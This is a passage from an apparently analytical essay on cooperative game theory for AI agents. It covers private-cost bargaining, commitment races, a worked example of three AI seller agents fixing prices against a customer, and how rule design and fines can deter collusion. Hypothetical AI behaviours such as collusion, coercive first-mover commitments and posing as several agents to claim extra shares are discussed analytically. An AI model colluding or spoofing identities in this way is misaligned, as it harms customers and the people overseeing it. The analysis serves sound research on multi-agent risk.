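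Another assumption is that everyone knows the payoffs. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that work on mutually transparent agents had neglected the losses that private information causes. Suppose a joint project earns 10, and one agent's cost is either 2 or 8, with equal probability. If the other agent must make a single offer without knowing the cost, it does best to offer 2, which brings it 4 on average, while an offer of 8 would bring it 2. But half the time the cost is 8, so the first agent refuses and they lose a project worth doing.

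The agent with the private cost could prove what that cost is, but if the cost is 2 and the other agent offers only 2, it gains nothing by doing so. Both do better if the first agent reveals its cost on condition that the second pays that cost plus 0.5. The project then always goes ahead, the second agent gets 4.5 on average, and the first always gains 0.5. AI agents might be able to enforce this condition by checking each other's code, but they would again have to agree on the 0.5.

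Shared code could also make agreements binding, provided that each agent runs the program it shows. Agents may then race to commit first. If one proves before the others do that it will accept nothing less than an unfairly large share, its partners may have to choose between accepting those terms and getting no deal. A model therefore needs to specify who can commit first and whether the others can refuse to look at the proof.

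Transferable utility is a reasonable assumption for agents that trade money or computing time for their owners. It is less reasonable for agents with goals that neither can advance. For example, an agent whose only task is to keep certain data private may have no use for extra computing time, so other agents can't get its consent by offering some.

Finally, agents may not have separate interests. If two of the three agents in the majority game work for the same owner, they already have a majority and the cycle disappears, but the third agent gets nothing. Counting the two as independent players would make the game look less stable than it is.

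### Three sellers and a customer

A small example shows how these choices affect a forecast. Three AI agents sell to the same customer, and each makes a normal profit, counted as 0. Any two of them can fix prices and gain 6 between them, while the third gains nothing and the customer loses 10. If all three fix prices, they can gain 7.5 in total, and the customer loses 15. Suppose first that the agents can pay each other, enforce their agreements and lose nothing by waiting.

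| Solution or bargaining rule | Who fixes prices | Agents' gains | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | No prediction, because it is empty | – | – |
| Shapley value or nucleolus | All three, by assumption | 2.5 each | 15 |
| Coalitional Nash solution | All three | 3, 3 and 1.5 | 15 |
| Random proposer, agreements final | Two | 4 and 2 | 10 |
| Whoever refuses proposes next, agreements final | Two | 3 and 3 | 10 |
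| Random proposer, agreements can grow | Two at first, then all three | Depend on later bargaining | 10, then 15 |

A modeller who assumed that all the agents would form one efficient coalition (efficient only for the sellers) would predict a cartel of three and a loss of 15 for the customer. That prediction and the agents' gains both depend on the protocol. But in every row with a prediction, at least two agents fix prices, the customer loses at least 10, and the agents gain less than the customer loses.

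The surviving conclusion still depends on enforcement. If the agents meet only once and a partner can secretly undercut the agreed price to earn 5 instead of 3, no price-fixing agreement will hold. The conclusion depends less on the assumption that the excluded agent gains nothing. If that agent instead gained 4 from the higher prices, two agents would still fix prices under equilibrium binding agreements, just as two players form a pair in Maskin's public-good game.

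Including the customer in the talks doesn't restore stability. The customer can prevent price-fixing by paying just two agents, because the third can't fix prices alone. Suppose the customer pays A and B 3.5 each. C, left with nothing, can offer A 4 to fix prices and keep 2. The customer can then pay A 4.5 and C 2.5, which leaves B with nothing and looking for a partner. The four-player game has no core either. Any two agents and the customer can avoid all losses without the third agent, so a division in the core must give the third agent nothing. This is true of each agent, so all three would get nothing, but any two of them must get at least 6 between them because they can make that much by fixing prices.

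### Designing the rules

These difficulties are a reason to choose the rules instead of trying to predict what agents will do under any set of rules. Designers of the clearinghouses for doctors did this when they picked a procedure that led to stable matchings. AI developers may have even more control, because they can decide what agents remember, which identities count and which promises are enforceable.

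Suppose a designer wants the ten agents to reach a stable division of the pie. The game has a core only if the vote must be unanimous, because even if the rules require nine votes instead of six, nine agents can still take the tenth one's share. Under unanimity, every division is in the core. The designer could start with equal shares and require everyone's consent to change them, but any agent could then block a useful change. If the system doesn't verify identities, an agent could also claim several shares by posing as several agents.

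The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers should agree on compatible bargaining procedures before they deploy their systems. Developers don't yet know which procedure will favour their own system, so they have less to argue about than the systems will have later. Alternatively, they could build one joint system. Neither solution is certain to work, because developers in a close race may choose before they learn what the others have chosen. A joint system also brings back the question of how much weight to give each party's goals.

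Conitzer argues that designers should be careful about which commitments they build into agents. In his example, a perfect predictor pays an agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would otherwise cause a disaster costing everyone the equivalent of $1,000. According to Conitzer, an agent following functional decision theory would cause the disaster even if it first learned of the game after the predictor had decided not to pay. A commitment that looks profitable in advance can therefore have terrible results when carried out. He recommends starting with limited theories for specific settings, such as security, where researchers already compute the best strategy for a defender to commit to.

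Stability can also be harmful. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes a research agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, focused on achieving cooperation. Tools that help agents cooperate could also help sellers maintain a cartel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

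Dai's argument about merging raises the same issue. He worries that an AI people can shut down or change couldn't merge with one they can't, and would be less competitive as a result. But if the merger would have harmed other people, this limit protects them, just as the customer would benefit if the three sellers couldn't merge.

A platform could try to protect the customer by fining agents that fix prices. If the fine is 20 per agreement and the platform detects 40% of agreements, the expected fine is 8. Neither two nor three agents can then gain by fixing prices, so they have no reason to do so under any of the protocols in the table. If the platform detects only 35%, the expected fine falls to 7. Two agents still lose by fixing prices, but all three together gain 0.5. The game then has a core, so the agents have a stable way to share their gains, which they lacked when there was no fine.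 Every division in the core comes from a cartel of three that costs the customer 15.
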